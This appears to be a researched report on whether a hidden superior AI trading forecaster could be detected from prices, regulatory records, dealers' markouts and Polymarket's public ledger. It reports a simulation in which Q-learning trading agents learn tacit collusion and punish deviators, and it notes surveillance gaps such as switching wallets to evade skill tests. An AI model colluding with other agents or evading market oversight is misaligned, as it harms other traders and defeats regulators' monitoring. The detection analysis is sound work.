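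Bai and colleagues tested one of these explanations, that companies were just telling investors more of what managers already knew. In that case, prices would predict earnings better, but managers would learn nothing new and their investment decisions would not improve. In the data, investment did become a better predictor of later earnings. The informativeness of prices also rose more for companies with many institutional investors and for those with traded options, which suggests that investors were finding information themselves. The test can separate investors' research from company disclosure, but it can't show whether one brilliant investor or thousands of competent ones did that research.

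Whether prices become noticeably more accurate also depends on who is measuring. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) distinguishes new facts, such as an investor's discovery that a supplier has unexpectedly strong orders, from better analysis of public records. When an AI can infer most of a company's sales from public reports, the AI's owner has less reason to trade on news about the supplier, so less of that news reaches the price. But the AI's trades also convey its analysis, through the price, to people who could not have done it themselves.

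In Shimao's numerical model, as advanced AI spread, an observer with limited tools learned about 36 per cent more from prices, while one with advanced tools learned 13 per cent less. A test on 58,807 quarterly earnings results supports the idea that observers with different tools learn different amounts from the same price. Adding current market data, including the share price, reduced a simple forecasting model's error by 0.60 per cent and a richer model's by only 0.14 per cent. An observer looking for a secret forecaster should therefore compare prices with the best public AI, since prices could beat a simple model just because many traders use better ones.

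A modern model might find that public data predicted share returns in the past but no longer do. This also would not establish that a powerful new trader had arrived, because the past predictability may be visible only in hindsight. In *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data*, Martin and Nagel (2019) model investors who must learn how hundreds of company characteristics affect future profits. These investors use the available data as well as anyone could, but chance patterns in past profits lead them to give some characteristics too much weight and others too little. A researcher with later data can see those mistakes, so the characteristics appear to have predicted returns.

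With few characteristics and many companies, investors learn the right weights and this illusion nearly disappears. When the number of characteristics is comparable to the number of companies, standard tests find predictability almost every time, even though no investor could have profited from it. Researchers can avoid this error by making each prediction using only data that existed at the time. When Martin and Nagel did this with the past returns of US shares, they found some predictability in the early decades but essentially none in the most recent 15 years. Today's language models cannot explain that disappearance, because the paper appeared in 2019.

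### Better AI could make prices less accurate

A forecaster that knows more does not necessarily make prices more informative. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) simulated a market, based on Kyle's model, with several informed AI traders. The traders used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. Without communicating, they learned to trade less aggressively than they normally would under competition. Their profits rose, and prices became less informative.

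This happened in two ways. When there was little noise trading and prices were not very efficient, the programs learned to punish any program that traded too heavily. Its trades moved the price unusually far, and the others responded with a burst of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profits. In other conditions, bad luck led the programs to trade cautiously. A program that lost money on a bold trade because of noise traders seldom tried that trade again, so its estimate of the trade's value stayed too low. If the same trade made a lucky profit, the program repeated it often enough to correct its estimate.

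Dou and colleagues present the simulations as a proof of concept. A single secret forecaster would have no equally capable forecaster to collude with, and a sophisticated system should be able to avoid the second mistake by testing bold trades more often. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the work identifies one potential harm and that broader research is needed to establish whether AI helps or hurts prices overall.

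A lone forecaster has a simpler reason to hold back, because its own trades move prices against it. In the model in *Market Power and Price Informativeness* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Sundaresan, 2025), prices become less informative as large informed investors become more concentrated. *Institutional Ownership Concentration and Informational Efficiency* finds the same pattern in market data. A one-percentage-point increase in the concentration of active institutional ownership was associated with a fall in informativeness equal to 25.7 per cent of its average level. This market-wide result comes from a small sample, but the relationship was similar across individual shares. If a secret forecaster took business from many smaller investors and they stopped doing research, it could become very rich while prices became less accurate.

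Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, adds that prices cannot become perfectly accurate, because if they were, nobody would have a reason to pay for research (the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox). AI makes research cheaper, but Simonian argues that accuracy could become fragile if most traders relied on similar models.

### Would rivals notice their strategies failing?

Mollick's prediction depends on rivals' profits rather than on the accuracy of prices. Trading strategies do become less profitable when others discover them. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict share returns. Returns from using them were 26 per cent lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. The 26 per cent fall is a rough upper limit on how much of the original result was luck or over-fitting.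 McLean and Pontiff attribute most of the further fall to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

No secret AI was needed to erode the profits from known trading strategies, which are now small in large companies' shares. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) tested more than 200 published strategies on large shares after 2005 and found a median abnormal return of 0.09 per cent a month, with a t-statistic of 0.45. *AlphaAgent* (2025) reports that standard trading signals for Chinese shares lost nearly all their predictive power within five years. It attributes this mostly to crowding, although the paper promotes its own system as the remedy.

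Trading strategies that use AI also seem to perform worse over time. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, then simulated trades based on its answers. Before trading costs, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang treat this decline as suggestive evidence that wider use of AI made prices more efficient.

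The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because more than half of the decline came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Chance could easily explain the early fall, since a Sharpe ratio from a single quarter has a standard error of about 2. But someone looking for a hidden AI trader at the time could have taken the fall as evidence of one.

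*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similarly gradual decline from early 2023 to early 2025 in strategies based on foundation models, large AI models that people adapt to many tasks. There was no sudden break when Google published its forecasting model TimesFM or its successor. The arrival of a secret model might not cause a visible break either, particularly if its owner increased its trading slowly.

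Many trading strategies fail for reasons unrelated to competitors. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compared strategies' simulated past performance with their first year of actual trading. Performance fell most for strategies launched after an unusually good period for their type, by more than 3 percentage points after adjusting for volatility, and improved slightly for those launched after the worst periods. The number of similar strategies launched in the same year had no direct effect on the average decline. Firms tend to launch a strategy when its recent results look good, and those results are partly luck.

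The better a rival's strategy was, the sooner the rival could be sure that something had changed. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio falls from 2 to 1, the rival needs about nine years of new returns for the change to reach three standard errors, but if it falls from 10 to 5, a little over four months is enough. Mollick is therefore most likely to be right about fast trading firms with very steady profits, and least likely about funds that make a few large bets a year.

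A rival fund can learn more by continuing to record its forecasts after they stop making money. Suppose it predicts earnings and buys shares before good results. If its predictions become less accurate, the problem is its model or a change in the companies. If they are as accurate as before but the shares have already risen by the time it buys, other traders are reaching the same conclusions first. The fund could then check whether forecasts from the best public AI would have justified those higher prices. If so, ordinary competition is enough to explain the lost profits.

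If market prices were regularly more accurate than the best public systems, the fund would need to work out why. Trading by insiders could explain the lead for takeovers, company earnings and even official crop reports, but hardly for hurricanes or earthquakes, because nobody knows the outcome in advance. A consistent lead across many such subjects would be the strongest sign of a superior forecaster that prices could give. But a firm with satellite images, a large team of specialists and only public AI might produce the same lead for hurricanes, and very few markets cover earthquakes.

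## What can exchanges, brokers and regulators see that outsiders cannot?

Unlike the public, exchanges, brokers and regulators can link trades to accounts, and often accounts to people. They built their systems to catch lawbreakers, so a lawful forecaster would attract their attention mainly if its trades looked like insider trading.

Suppose a forecaster reads published trial results and concludes that the authorities will approve a small company's drug. It buys $3 million of the company's shares over a week. The authorities approve the drug, the shares rise by 40 per cent, and the forecaster sells them for a profit of $1.2 million.

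### From alert to case

US exchanges must police their own markets, and many hire the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to do much of the work. After news moves a stock's price sharply, surveillance software searches for accounts that traded in the right direction just beforehand. A trade looks more suspicious if it is large for the account, if the account has never traded the stock before, or if it used options about to expire. The forecaster's purchase would probably raise an alert if it came from a quiet account, but would look routine in an account that traded hundreds of stocks every day.

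Other programs search for manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to give a false impression of demand, then cancels them before anyone can trade with them. A forecaster doesn't need to do this, but a program that constantly cancels and replaces its orders may set off the same alerts.

The forecaster's broker knows the customer's name, business and usual trading. US brokers must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, normally within 30 days of detecting them. In the EU and the UK, brokers and exchanges must send a suspicious transaction and order report to the national regulator without delay. They need only reasonable suspicion, and they must not tell the customer about the report.

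Investigators then try to connect the trader to someone who knew the news. FINRA asks the company and its advisers who knew, and when. It also sends them a list of people and firms that traded and asks whether they recognise any names. A shared address, a former employer or a phone call at the right time can lead investigators from an alert to a case. The forecaster would have no such connection to the company or the drug authority, except by coincidence.

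The SEC's Analysis and Detection Center also looks for traders with a series of well-timed trades in different companies, and then for a person or firm that could have leaked all the news. According to an SEC statement quoted by Securities Docket, the centre started a case about the sale of the manufacturer Kaman, in which two traders allegedly made more than $1 million after a tip from the head of a subsidiary. A forecaster with a long series of successes would be an obvious candidate for this search, but investigators would not find a common source because its successes would come from companies with different banks, lawyers and printers.

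FINRA can discipline brokers but not their customers, so it refers suspected insiders to the SEC, which brings relatively few cases. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reports that the consultancy Brattle counted 506 SEC enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, 13 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, cites a private count of 313 standalone actions. Insider trading has typically made up less than a tenth of standalone actions, which would mean about 30 cases. With so few cases, regulators can easily close an alert if they find no leak.

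### What each record contains

| Record | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail (US) | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades in US shares and listed options, with a code for each customer | Customers' names, futures, private contracts |
| Electronic blue sheets (US) | Completed trades with customers' names and addresses, on request | Orders that did not lead to a trade |
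| Large-trader identifiers (US) | A number that links a big trader's accounts at different brokers | Traders below the size limits |
| Quarterly holdings reports (US, public) | Large managers' holdings of US shares and some options | Short sales, futures, trades within the quarter |
| Form PF (US, confidential) | Private funds' returns, borrowing and main exposures | Firms that trade only their owners' money |
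| Transaction reports (EU and UK) | Completed trades, with the identities of buyer and seller | Orders that did not lead to a trade |

The Consolidated Audit Trail would be the most useful of these for finding a secret forecaster in US shares. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency ordered the exchanges in 2012 to create it, and they finished in July 2024. It received 154 trillion records that year, or about 610 billion per trading day, roughly ten times as many as its designers had expected. Its customer codes let regulators follow one trader across brokers, so splitting bets among several brokers would not hide a forecaster's full record from regulators.

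The system has recently become less powerful. In January 2026 the SEC ended the collection of customers' names and addresses and let the exchanges delete those already stored. Investigators can still identify a trader they already suspect by asking brokers who is behind a code, but they can no longer search the whole database for, say, everyone who lives at a particular address. In March the SEC also allowed the deletion of data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Three years of trading at a true Sharpe ratio of 2 gives an expected t-statistic of about 3.5, which is too low to pick out one skilled trader among many thousands of customers.

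Concerns about cost and privacy led to most of these cuts. The SEC predicted in 2016 that the system would cost about $56 million a year, but its budget was $248 million for 2025 and is $156 million for 2026. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for sharing the bill (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The SEC approved a temporary replacement in March 2026, and the market maker Citadel Securities and a trade association are now challenging that too, with a supporting brief from the Cato Institute (2026).

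In November the SEC proposed repealing the 2012 rule, according to Newsroom America. Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the system would survive under the SEC's direct control. It is less clear how much data it would keep collecting, since the SEC's April release had asked the public whether the system was needed at all.

Traders must also register with the SEC as large traders if they trade $20 million or two million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month. The AI stock picker that would have made only about $1.5 million a year would have traded more than $200 million a month, so it would have had to register. Registration is confidential. It would help investigators assemble a forecaster's trades, but it would not mark the forecaster as unusual, because thousands of ordinary funds, banks and brokers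 are also registered.

The public sees far less. Managers with at least $100 million in US shares must publish their quarter-end holdings 45 days later, so a forecaster that held shares for a day at a time would reveal its positions on about one trading day in 63. The only US form that would show its returns directly is Form PF, on which hedge funds report monthly returns to the SEC. A firm with no outside investors generally does not have to file it, so the owner with the strongest reason for secrecy can lawfully avoid doing so.

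European transaction reports are unusual because they must identify the person or algorithm within the reporting firm that made each investment decision, under technical rules drafted by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The UK kept this requirement when it left the EU. A regulator could sort a trading firm's results by algorithm and find one that was exceptionally profitable. But the firm chooses the code that identifies each algorithm, and the code doesn't show whether the algorithm is a simple trading rule or an advanced AI. If a hedge fund trades through a broker, this part of the report may not identify the fund at all, because the broker reports who made the decision within its own firm.

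### What falls outside the records

No single regulator sees all of an owner's trading across markets. The SEC's audit trail covers shares and listed options, while another US agency oversees futures. Foreign regulators hold the records for their own markets and can share them under international agreements, but usually only when another regulator asks about a particular case.

Private derivatives can also hide the size of a trader's positions. Archegos, a firm that invested one family's money, collapsed in 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It held most of its positions through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays a client the return on a share. Public holdings reports did not show these positions, and none of the banks knew their total size. US regulators have since begun to collect data on such swaps.

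Pooled accounts, in which a bank or broker trades for many customers under one name, also hide who decided to trade. These gaps can slow an investigation without stopping it. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses investment banker of feeding $41M healthcare insider trading ring* describes alleged trading through US brokers, UK spread-betting firms and accounts in other people's names, which the SEC still traced.

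A more basic problem for measuring skill is that missing records can make the visible profits misleading. If a firm buys shares in New York and sells futures in Frankfurt to hedge them, each regulator sees only half the trade. An investigator who saw only Jane Street's Indian trades in shares and futures would have thought the firm was a poor trader.

### Better analysis is not insider trading

US law treats insider trading as a kind of deception. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents at his workplace and bought their shares. The court held that he had no duty to the people who sold to him merely because he knew more. In 1997 the court extended liability to some such cases by ruling that someone who secretly trades on information entrusted to them deceives its source.

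European law bans trading on inside information however the trader obtained it, so it does not depend on deception in the same way. But it states that research and estimates based on public data are not in themselves inside information. A forecaster that combines public facts is therefore generally safe under both systems, however large its advantage. Even the prosecutors in the Klyushin case, described below, told an appeals court that the law does not punish mere "structural disparities in information".

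An AI that reads millions of documents may read a leaked one, and its owner might struggle to prove that the leak had not influenced a particular trade. If the laboratory were a listed company, staff who knew about the secret system could not lawfully buy its shares. Neither problem would affect most of the forecaster's trades.

Regulators have other reasons to be interested in AI traders. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined a trading AI called Val that profits from differences between market prices and fair value. Hall thought Val would make markets more efficient, but worried that it might fail in unfamiliar conditions, or that many similar systems would make the same mistake together. A regulator with these concerns might ask how a firm controls its algorithm, but would have little reason to ask how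 the algorithm became so good at forecasting.

### The Klyushin case

From January 2018 to September 2020, a group that included Vladislav Klyushin, the owner of a Moscow cybersecurity company, traded on stolen earnings reports. Hackers got the reports before publication by breaking into two companies that help businesses file their results with the SEC. According to *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, the group turned about $9 million into profits of close to $100 million on earnings trades. It lost close to $10 million on its other trades. A superior forecaster might also do best around earnings, but it should not do so badly on its other trades.

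Fortune (2023) reports that the investigation began in late 2019, when the SEC told the FBI about suspicious trading in the accounts of several Russians. This early clue from account data came only after nearly two years of trading, and the group kept trading for most of another year.

*Brief for the United States* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2024), filed in response to the appeal, presents the statistical evidence. The two hacked companies handled 44 per cent of earnings filings. If Klyushin's choice of shares had nothing to do with who filed the results, about 157 of his 356 earnings trades should have involved the two companies' clients. In fact 343 did, or 96 per cent. Maxwell Clarke, an SEC economist, testified that chance would produce such a pattern less than one time in a trillion.

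Clarke found two other patterns. When results differed substantially from analysts' forecasts, Klyushin had bet in the right direction about 85 per cent of the time. The odds of doing so by chance were also less than one in a trillion. Where investigators knew that hackers had downloaded a company's results, his trades always came after the download, and the odds of that happening by chance were below nine in a million.

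Only the 85 per cent success rate resembles what a superior forecaster would achieve. A forecaster would have no reason to prefer the clients of two filing companies or to time its trades to a hacker's downloads. Investigators can therefore distinguish stolen information from skill by checking whether a trader's success depends on a particular source of leaks. In this case, even if they had tested a million possible sources, the chance of finding so extreme a pattern by luck would have been about one in a million.

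These odds describe how often the pattern would arise without a connection, not the probability that Klyushin was innocent. A trader might also produce the pattern by specialising in an industry that happened to use one filing company, but this explanation is unlikely because Klyushin had traded 170 companies of different sizes in many industries. Clarke gave no opinion on what had caused the patterns, and the judge warned the jury not to treat his figures as an opinion on the cause.

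Investigators found the cause in computer records. One member of the group updated his personal iTunes account from an internet address that someone used four minutes later to steal a company's results. Investigators also found photographs of a laptop screen showing unpublished results. The jury convicted Klyushin in February 2023, and he received a nine-year sentence, but the US released him in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, NBC Connecticut reports.

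Klyushin had also pretended to have something like a superior forecaster. When staff at Saxo Bank asked about his well-timed earnings trades in April 2020, he said that a program called Preston gathered public data and recommended which shares to buy and sell. The staff wondered why a system supposedly built for long-term performance was making such large short-term gains. When the bank later tried a demonstration version, it seemed to do little more than display news and social media posts. The owner of a real forecaster could truthfully give a similar explanation, but would have to reveal some of the secret to make it convincing.

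### How much insider trading goes unnoticed?

Prosecutions show only the insiders who were caught. If prosecutors bring insider trading cases over 5 per cent of takeovers, insiders may have traded before 5 per cent of takeovers and been caught every time, or before 20 per cent and been caught a quarter of the time. The finance researchers Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš tried to tell these possibilities apart using US prosecutions. They model the decision to break the law and the chance of detection separately, using factors that should affect one more than the other.

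By one estimate, insider trading takes place before about one in five takeovers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and there is at least four times as much of it as prosecutions reveal. The estimate assumes that what affects whether people trade on inside information can be separated from what affects whether they are caught. A larger budget for regulators, for example, would probably catch more insiders but might also deter some, and a model could confuse the two effects.

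If the estimate is roughly right, insider trading would precede about 800 of the earnings announcements that 4,000 listed companies make each year. A forecaster that traded before earnings would be one more well-informed buyer among hundreds. Surveillance systems that miss most of the insider traders they were designed to catch would probably also miss many of a lawful forecaster's trades.

### Dealers who measure their losses

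A dealer has a more direct reason than a regulator to find skilled traders, because it loses money to them. Dealers who trade directly with clients often record how prices move after each trade, a measure called the markout. If a dealer sells a share to a client for $50.02 and the quoted midpoint is $50.05 five minutes later, the dealer is 3 cents worse off on that trade. One such loss is weak evidence of skill, but a client whose trades are usually followed by price moves in the client's favor will soon get worse prices or smaller limits.

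How soon a dealer can detect a client's skill depends on how long after each trade it measures the client's gains. Suppose a client's forecasts earn an average of 1 per cent over the 20 trading days after each trade, spread evenly, and the shares have a daily volatility of 2 per cent. If the dealer measures gains after one day, the average is only 0.05 per cent, and the dealer needs about 14,400 independent trades for an expected t-statistic of 3. If it measures them after 20 days, it needs about 720. Dealers who check only the first few minutes would catch a fast trader, but they could easily miss a forecaster whose gains take weeks to appear.

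A market maker on an exchange usually does not know who it is trading with, but it can sometimes find out in court. In May 2026, China announced a crackdown that hurt two US-listed brokers, Futu and Up Fintech. Someone had bought options that paid out when the brokers' shares fell. The market maker Susquehanna, which had sold many of these options, lost more than $70 million and sued 100 unknown traders on 29 June, just over five weeks after the announcement. Claims Journal's *Citadel Securities Asks to Join Susquehanna Insider-Trading Suit* (2026) reports that a judge froze accounts at three brokers and let Susquehanna demand the holders' names. Citadel Securities said it had lost $28 million.

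The traders had staked about $12 million, according to Now Finance's *美證交會據報調查海納國際有關內幕交易指控*, and Citadel Securities put their profits at about $137 million. By late July, more than 310 accounts had been identified in the case, according to Caixin's *独家｜富途老虎期权内幕交易案锁定账户超310个* (2026), and eight traders had made more than $80 million of those profits. Some account holders came forward voluntarily to get their money unfrozen.

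Susquehanna argues that only inside information could plausibly explain the bets, but it has not proved this. China had ordered the brokers to change their practices years earlier, so an outsider might have predicted further action, though predicting its timing to within about two weeks would have been much harder. A superior forecaster that could do so would look like the traders in this case, and might have its accounts frozen too. It could then have to explain in court how it had known, which a regulator might never have asked it to do.

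### Bookmakers and winning customers

Bookmakers can identify every customer and, in many places, refuse their bets. In 2017 Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner described a test of how quickly bookmakers react. The researchers averaged different bookmakers' odds on football matches instead of making their own forecasts, then converted the average into a probability and subtracted five percentage points as a safety margin. Next, they looked for a bookmaker whose odds were still generous at that lower probability. If the average odds implied a 50 per cent chance, for example, they used 45 per cent and would bet only with a bookmaker that paid more than $2.22 (1 / 0.45) for each dollar staked.

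Over ten years of past data covering nearly 480,000 matches, this strategy would have earned about 3.5 per cent per bet. The researchers then placed 265 bets with their own money and won a little under $1,000. Within months, bookmakers had sharply limited the researchers' stakes.

That profit was only about one standard error above zero, so the bookmakers could not have concluded from the results alone that these customers were likely to keep winning. Bookmakers commonly compare the odds a customer accepts with the final odds before the match, which are usually more accurate. Suppose a customer bets at even odds, and the final odds imply an average win probability of 53%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The bookmaker needs only 25 bets to reach a t-statistic of 3, compared with about 2,500 if it judged the customer by wins and losses.

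A bookmaker can therefore notice a superior forecaster long before the forecaster has won much money. It can also restrict someone with no forecasting skill, as happened to Kaunitz and his colleagues, who only looked for odds that were far from the bookmakers' average.

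## What has been found on prediction markets where every trade is public?

The prediction market Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can download. Each entry shows the price, the time and the wallets (accounts) involved. Each contract ends with a clear yes or no, so anyone can calculate what every wallet has won or lost. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analysed about 1.14 billion transaction records from more than 3.1 million wallets. Share markets have no public record like this, so Polymarket is the best place to look for a superior forecaster.

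The ledger does not name the wallets' owners. Polymarket's international site does not require customers to identify themselves, and one person can open many wallets. Kalshi knows who its customers are but does not publish their trades by account. *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Kalshi suspended Mark Moran, a US Senate candidate, after he traded on contracts about his own campaign. Outsiders could not have linked those trades to Moran from Kalshi's public data. They also cannot check the record of the founder who reported turning $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi.

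Researchers can still measure informed trading across Kalshi. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) applied an adapted version of Kyle's *λ*, a measure of how much trades move prices, to 41.6 million trades. Informed traders moved prices more in "single-name" markets, where fewer people are likely to hold the relevant information, than in broad-based ones. Yet market makers earned twice as much per contract in the single-name markets, because customers overpaid for "yes" contracts that mostly ended in "no". A market maker that looked only at its total profit might therefore miss its losses to better-informed traders.

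### Reversing the direction of every bet

In April 2026 Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, of London Business School and Yale, published a test for skill that they had run on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. Nechepurenko (2026) describes the method, called sign randomisation, in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. For each account, a computer keeps the contracts, sizes, prices and times of all trades but randomly keeps or reverses their direction. It reverses all of an account's trades on one event together, because bets on "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" amount to the same bet. It repeats this 10,000 times and compares the account's actual profit with the simulated profits. If fewer than 5 per cent of the reruns did as well, the account counts as a skilled winner.

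Suppose an account bets on ten unrelated events, each time buying 1,000 contracts at 50 cents. It wins nine bets and loses one, for a profit of $4,000. Reversing a bet turns a $500 gain into a $500 loss, so each rerun is like tossing ten coins. At least nine coins land heads in 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or 1.1 per cent, so the account passes. With eight wins, the figure would be 5.5 per cent and the account would narrowly fail.

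A steady forecaster would eventually pass the test. One that won 60 per cent of even-odds bets would need about 70 events to have an even chance of passing. An insider who made $400,000 on a single event could never pass, because half of the reruns would produce the same profit. Winning four bets out of four would not be enough either, since one rerun in 16 would match that record. Gómez-Cram and colleagues limited their main analysis to accounts that had traded in at least ten events.

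The test classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14 per cent, as skilled winners. Another 29 per cent made money but could have done so by luck. Skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30 per cent of all gains, and the lucky winners took most of the rest. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, only 12 per cent of the top earners were skilled winners. Ranking accounts by profit to find a superior forecaster would therefore turn up mostly lucky traders.

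A 5 per cent threshold can let through up to 5 per cent of unskilled accounts, so the figure of 3.14 per cent is not evidence of skill on its own. The better evidence is that skill seemed to persist. When Gómez-Cram and colleagues split the events at random into two sets, 44 per cent of the accounts that passed on the first set also passed on the second. Studies of mutual fund managers have found a figure of about 10 per cent.

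Lopsided bets could explain part of that persistence. Suppose an account with no skill bets against ten unrelated long shots at a fair price of 90 cents each. It has a 35 per cent chance of winning all ten. If it does, only one rerun in 1,024 would do as well, so it would pass the test for skill. It would have the same chance of passing on another ten bets. If customers overpay for long shots on Polymarket as they do on Kalshi, the account would make money without knowing anything about the events. As of May 2026, Gómez-Cram and colleagues had not released their list of skilled accounts, so outsiders could not check how many bet this way.

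The test also cannot show where an advantage comes from. Nechepurenko points out that a weather modeller, a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly and an official with regular access to secrets could all pass. The Jerusalem Post reports that skilled accounts tend to be the first to react to new information, which may reflect speed more than better forecasting. An employee who could see the answers to a dozen contracts might also pass as easily as a brilliant forecaster, and repeated access of this kind is a realistic possibility. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* describes a former Google engineer accused of using the company's confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket.

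Finding one extraordinary account would require a stricter version of the test. With 10,000 reruns, the test cannot show that the probability of getting a result by luck is below about one in 10,000. If 1.72 million unskilled accounts all traded often enough, about 170 could reach that level by luck. To keep the risk of any false alarm to 5 per cent, the threshold would have to be about one in 34 million. The forecaster that wins 60 per cent of its bets would then need about 730 events to reach the threshold. Its owner could still evade the test by using a new wallet for each event.

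### Accounts that bet once

Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to find possible one-time insiders. It flagged accounts that opened no more than seven days before an event, traded only on that event, and stopped when it ended. Each account also had to trade at least $1,000 and make a profit of at least $1,000. The 1,950 flagged accounts made an average profit of about $15,000 and a median profit of about $2,800.

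These accounts' net buying strongly predicted final outcomes (t-statistic 8.65), but some of this success comes from the selection rule, which includes only accounts that made money. Their net buying also predicted the next price change, which is a less circular test, though the t-statistic was only 2.54. Nechepurenko adds that curious newcomers, promotional schemes and traders who open new accounts for privacy would also fit the description, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 1,950 accounts belonged to insiders. A superior forecaster that changed wallets to avoid the skill test would probably appear on this list instead.

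Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched for suspicious bets in a different way. They covered more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored each combination of wallet and contract, since an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score combines five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's
- how large it was compared with the same wallet's other bets
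- how much profit it made
- how soon before the event the wallet placed it
- how far the wallet's trades favoured one side

The screen flagged 210,718 combinations, which won 69.9 per cent of the time and made an estimated $143 million in anomalous profit, or about $680 each. Mitts and Ofir report that the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance. In a sample this large, a gap of six or seven percentage points would be enough to produce that figure if the bets were independent. And because profit is one of the five signals, flagged bets should win more often than others even without insiders.

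Mitts and Ofir accept that some of the pattern may be coincidence and that a winning bet may be one half of a hedge. They still consider $143 million a conservative figure, because the screen leaves out sales, positions under $500 and insiders who deliberately bet small. Whether the figure is too high or too low depends on how many lucky bets it includes, and that number cannot be determined from the public ledger.

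A superior forecaster would produce several of the same signals as an insider. It would bet more when the price was further from its estimate, usually take one side, and make money. Timing is more likely to separate the two. In the hours before the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, six new wallets bet on the attack and made about $1.2 million. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news, when the price implied a 17 per cent chance. A forecaster might have judged an attack likely weeks earlier, but public information would rarely give it a reason to wait until the last hour.

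### How far prices move before the news

Nechepurenko's information leakage score measures contracts rather than accounts. Like the early share of a share-price move around earnings, it compares the change before the news with the whole change:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

In the drug example, the contract opened at 60 cents. If the forecaster's buying raises the price to 75 cents and the regulator then approves the drug, the score is 15 / 40, or 37.5 per cent. If the regulator rejects it, the score is 15 / −60, or −25 per cent. Because the forecaster's estimate of 75 per cent was right, a quarter of such contracts should have negative scores. Someone who had seen the regulator's decision would almost always move the price in the right direction, which gives a positive score. A mixture of positive and negative scores over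 many contracts would therefore suggest forecasting rather than leaks, but a single score is weak evidence of who was buying.

The score depends heavily on when the news became public. Nechepurenko calculated it for a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026, on which people traded $269 million. The score was 11 per cent when measured from 3 April, the date news reports gave for the entry, but −33 per cent when measured from an hour before the contract settled. The 11 per cent figure could also be wrong if rumours appeared earlier on social media. Nechepurenko also requires an opening price between 10 and 90 cents, a total move of at least 5 cents and a complete price history. Of 18 contracts on the same conflict, only this one met all the requirements.

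In a pilot study by Nechepurenko of 725 contracts, which used a rough estimate of when the news broke, the leakage score did not separate contracts settled by news events from a matched comparison group. The score can also miss informed buying in contracts with deadlines, which account for most documented cases of suspected insider trading. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) puts the proportion at 87.5 per cent, although Nechepurenko's published list has only eight cases. The price of a contract with a deadline should fall as time passes without the event. If the chance of an attack within 30 days starts at 50 per cent and the daily risk is constant, it should fall to about 29 per cent after 15 quiet days. If the contract still costs 50 cents at that point, it may have attracted an informed buyer, but its leakage score is zero because the score compares the price with the opening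 price.

### Long shots on military action

In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, looked for large bets on unlikely outcomes. It defined these long shots as purchases of at least $2,500 by one wallet within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. Such bets should win no more than 35 per cent of the time if prices are accurate. Across all markets on Polymarket, 14 per cent of 66,425 long shots won, but in markets on military action, 52 per cent did.

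Before the US attack on Iran in June 2025, for example, traders placed 19 long-shot bets, totaling about $164,000, that it would happen by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday. They placed most of these bets in the last few hours before the attack. Eight wallets made a combined profit of $1.8 million. Those wallets had no winning long-shot bets on the contracts for the Thursday or the Friday, when no attack came.

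The gap between 14 and 52 per cent is hard to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. All 19 bets won because of one attack, so they count as little more than one success. If a few surprise attacks account for most of the winning military bets, the 52 per cent could change a lot after a few more events. The collective also acknowledges that markets can be wrong. Long shots on Donald Trump did unusually well in 2024 because traders had underestimated his chances.

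The collective found that winning long shots on military action outnumbered losing ones in most of the final 12 hours before a market closed. But it counted those hours back from when Polymarket settled each contract, which may be some time after the event, so a few of the winning bets could have come from people who saw the news before the price adjusted.

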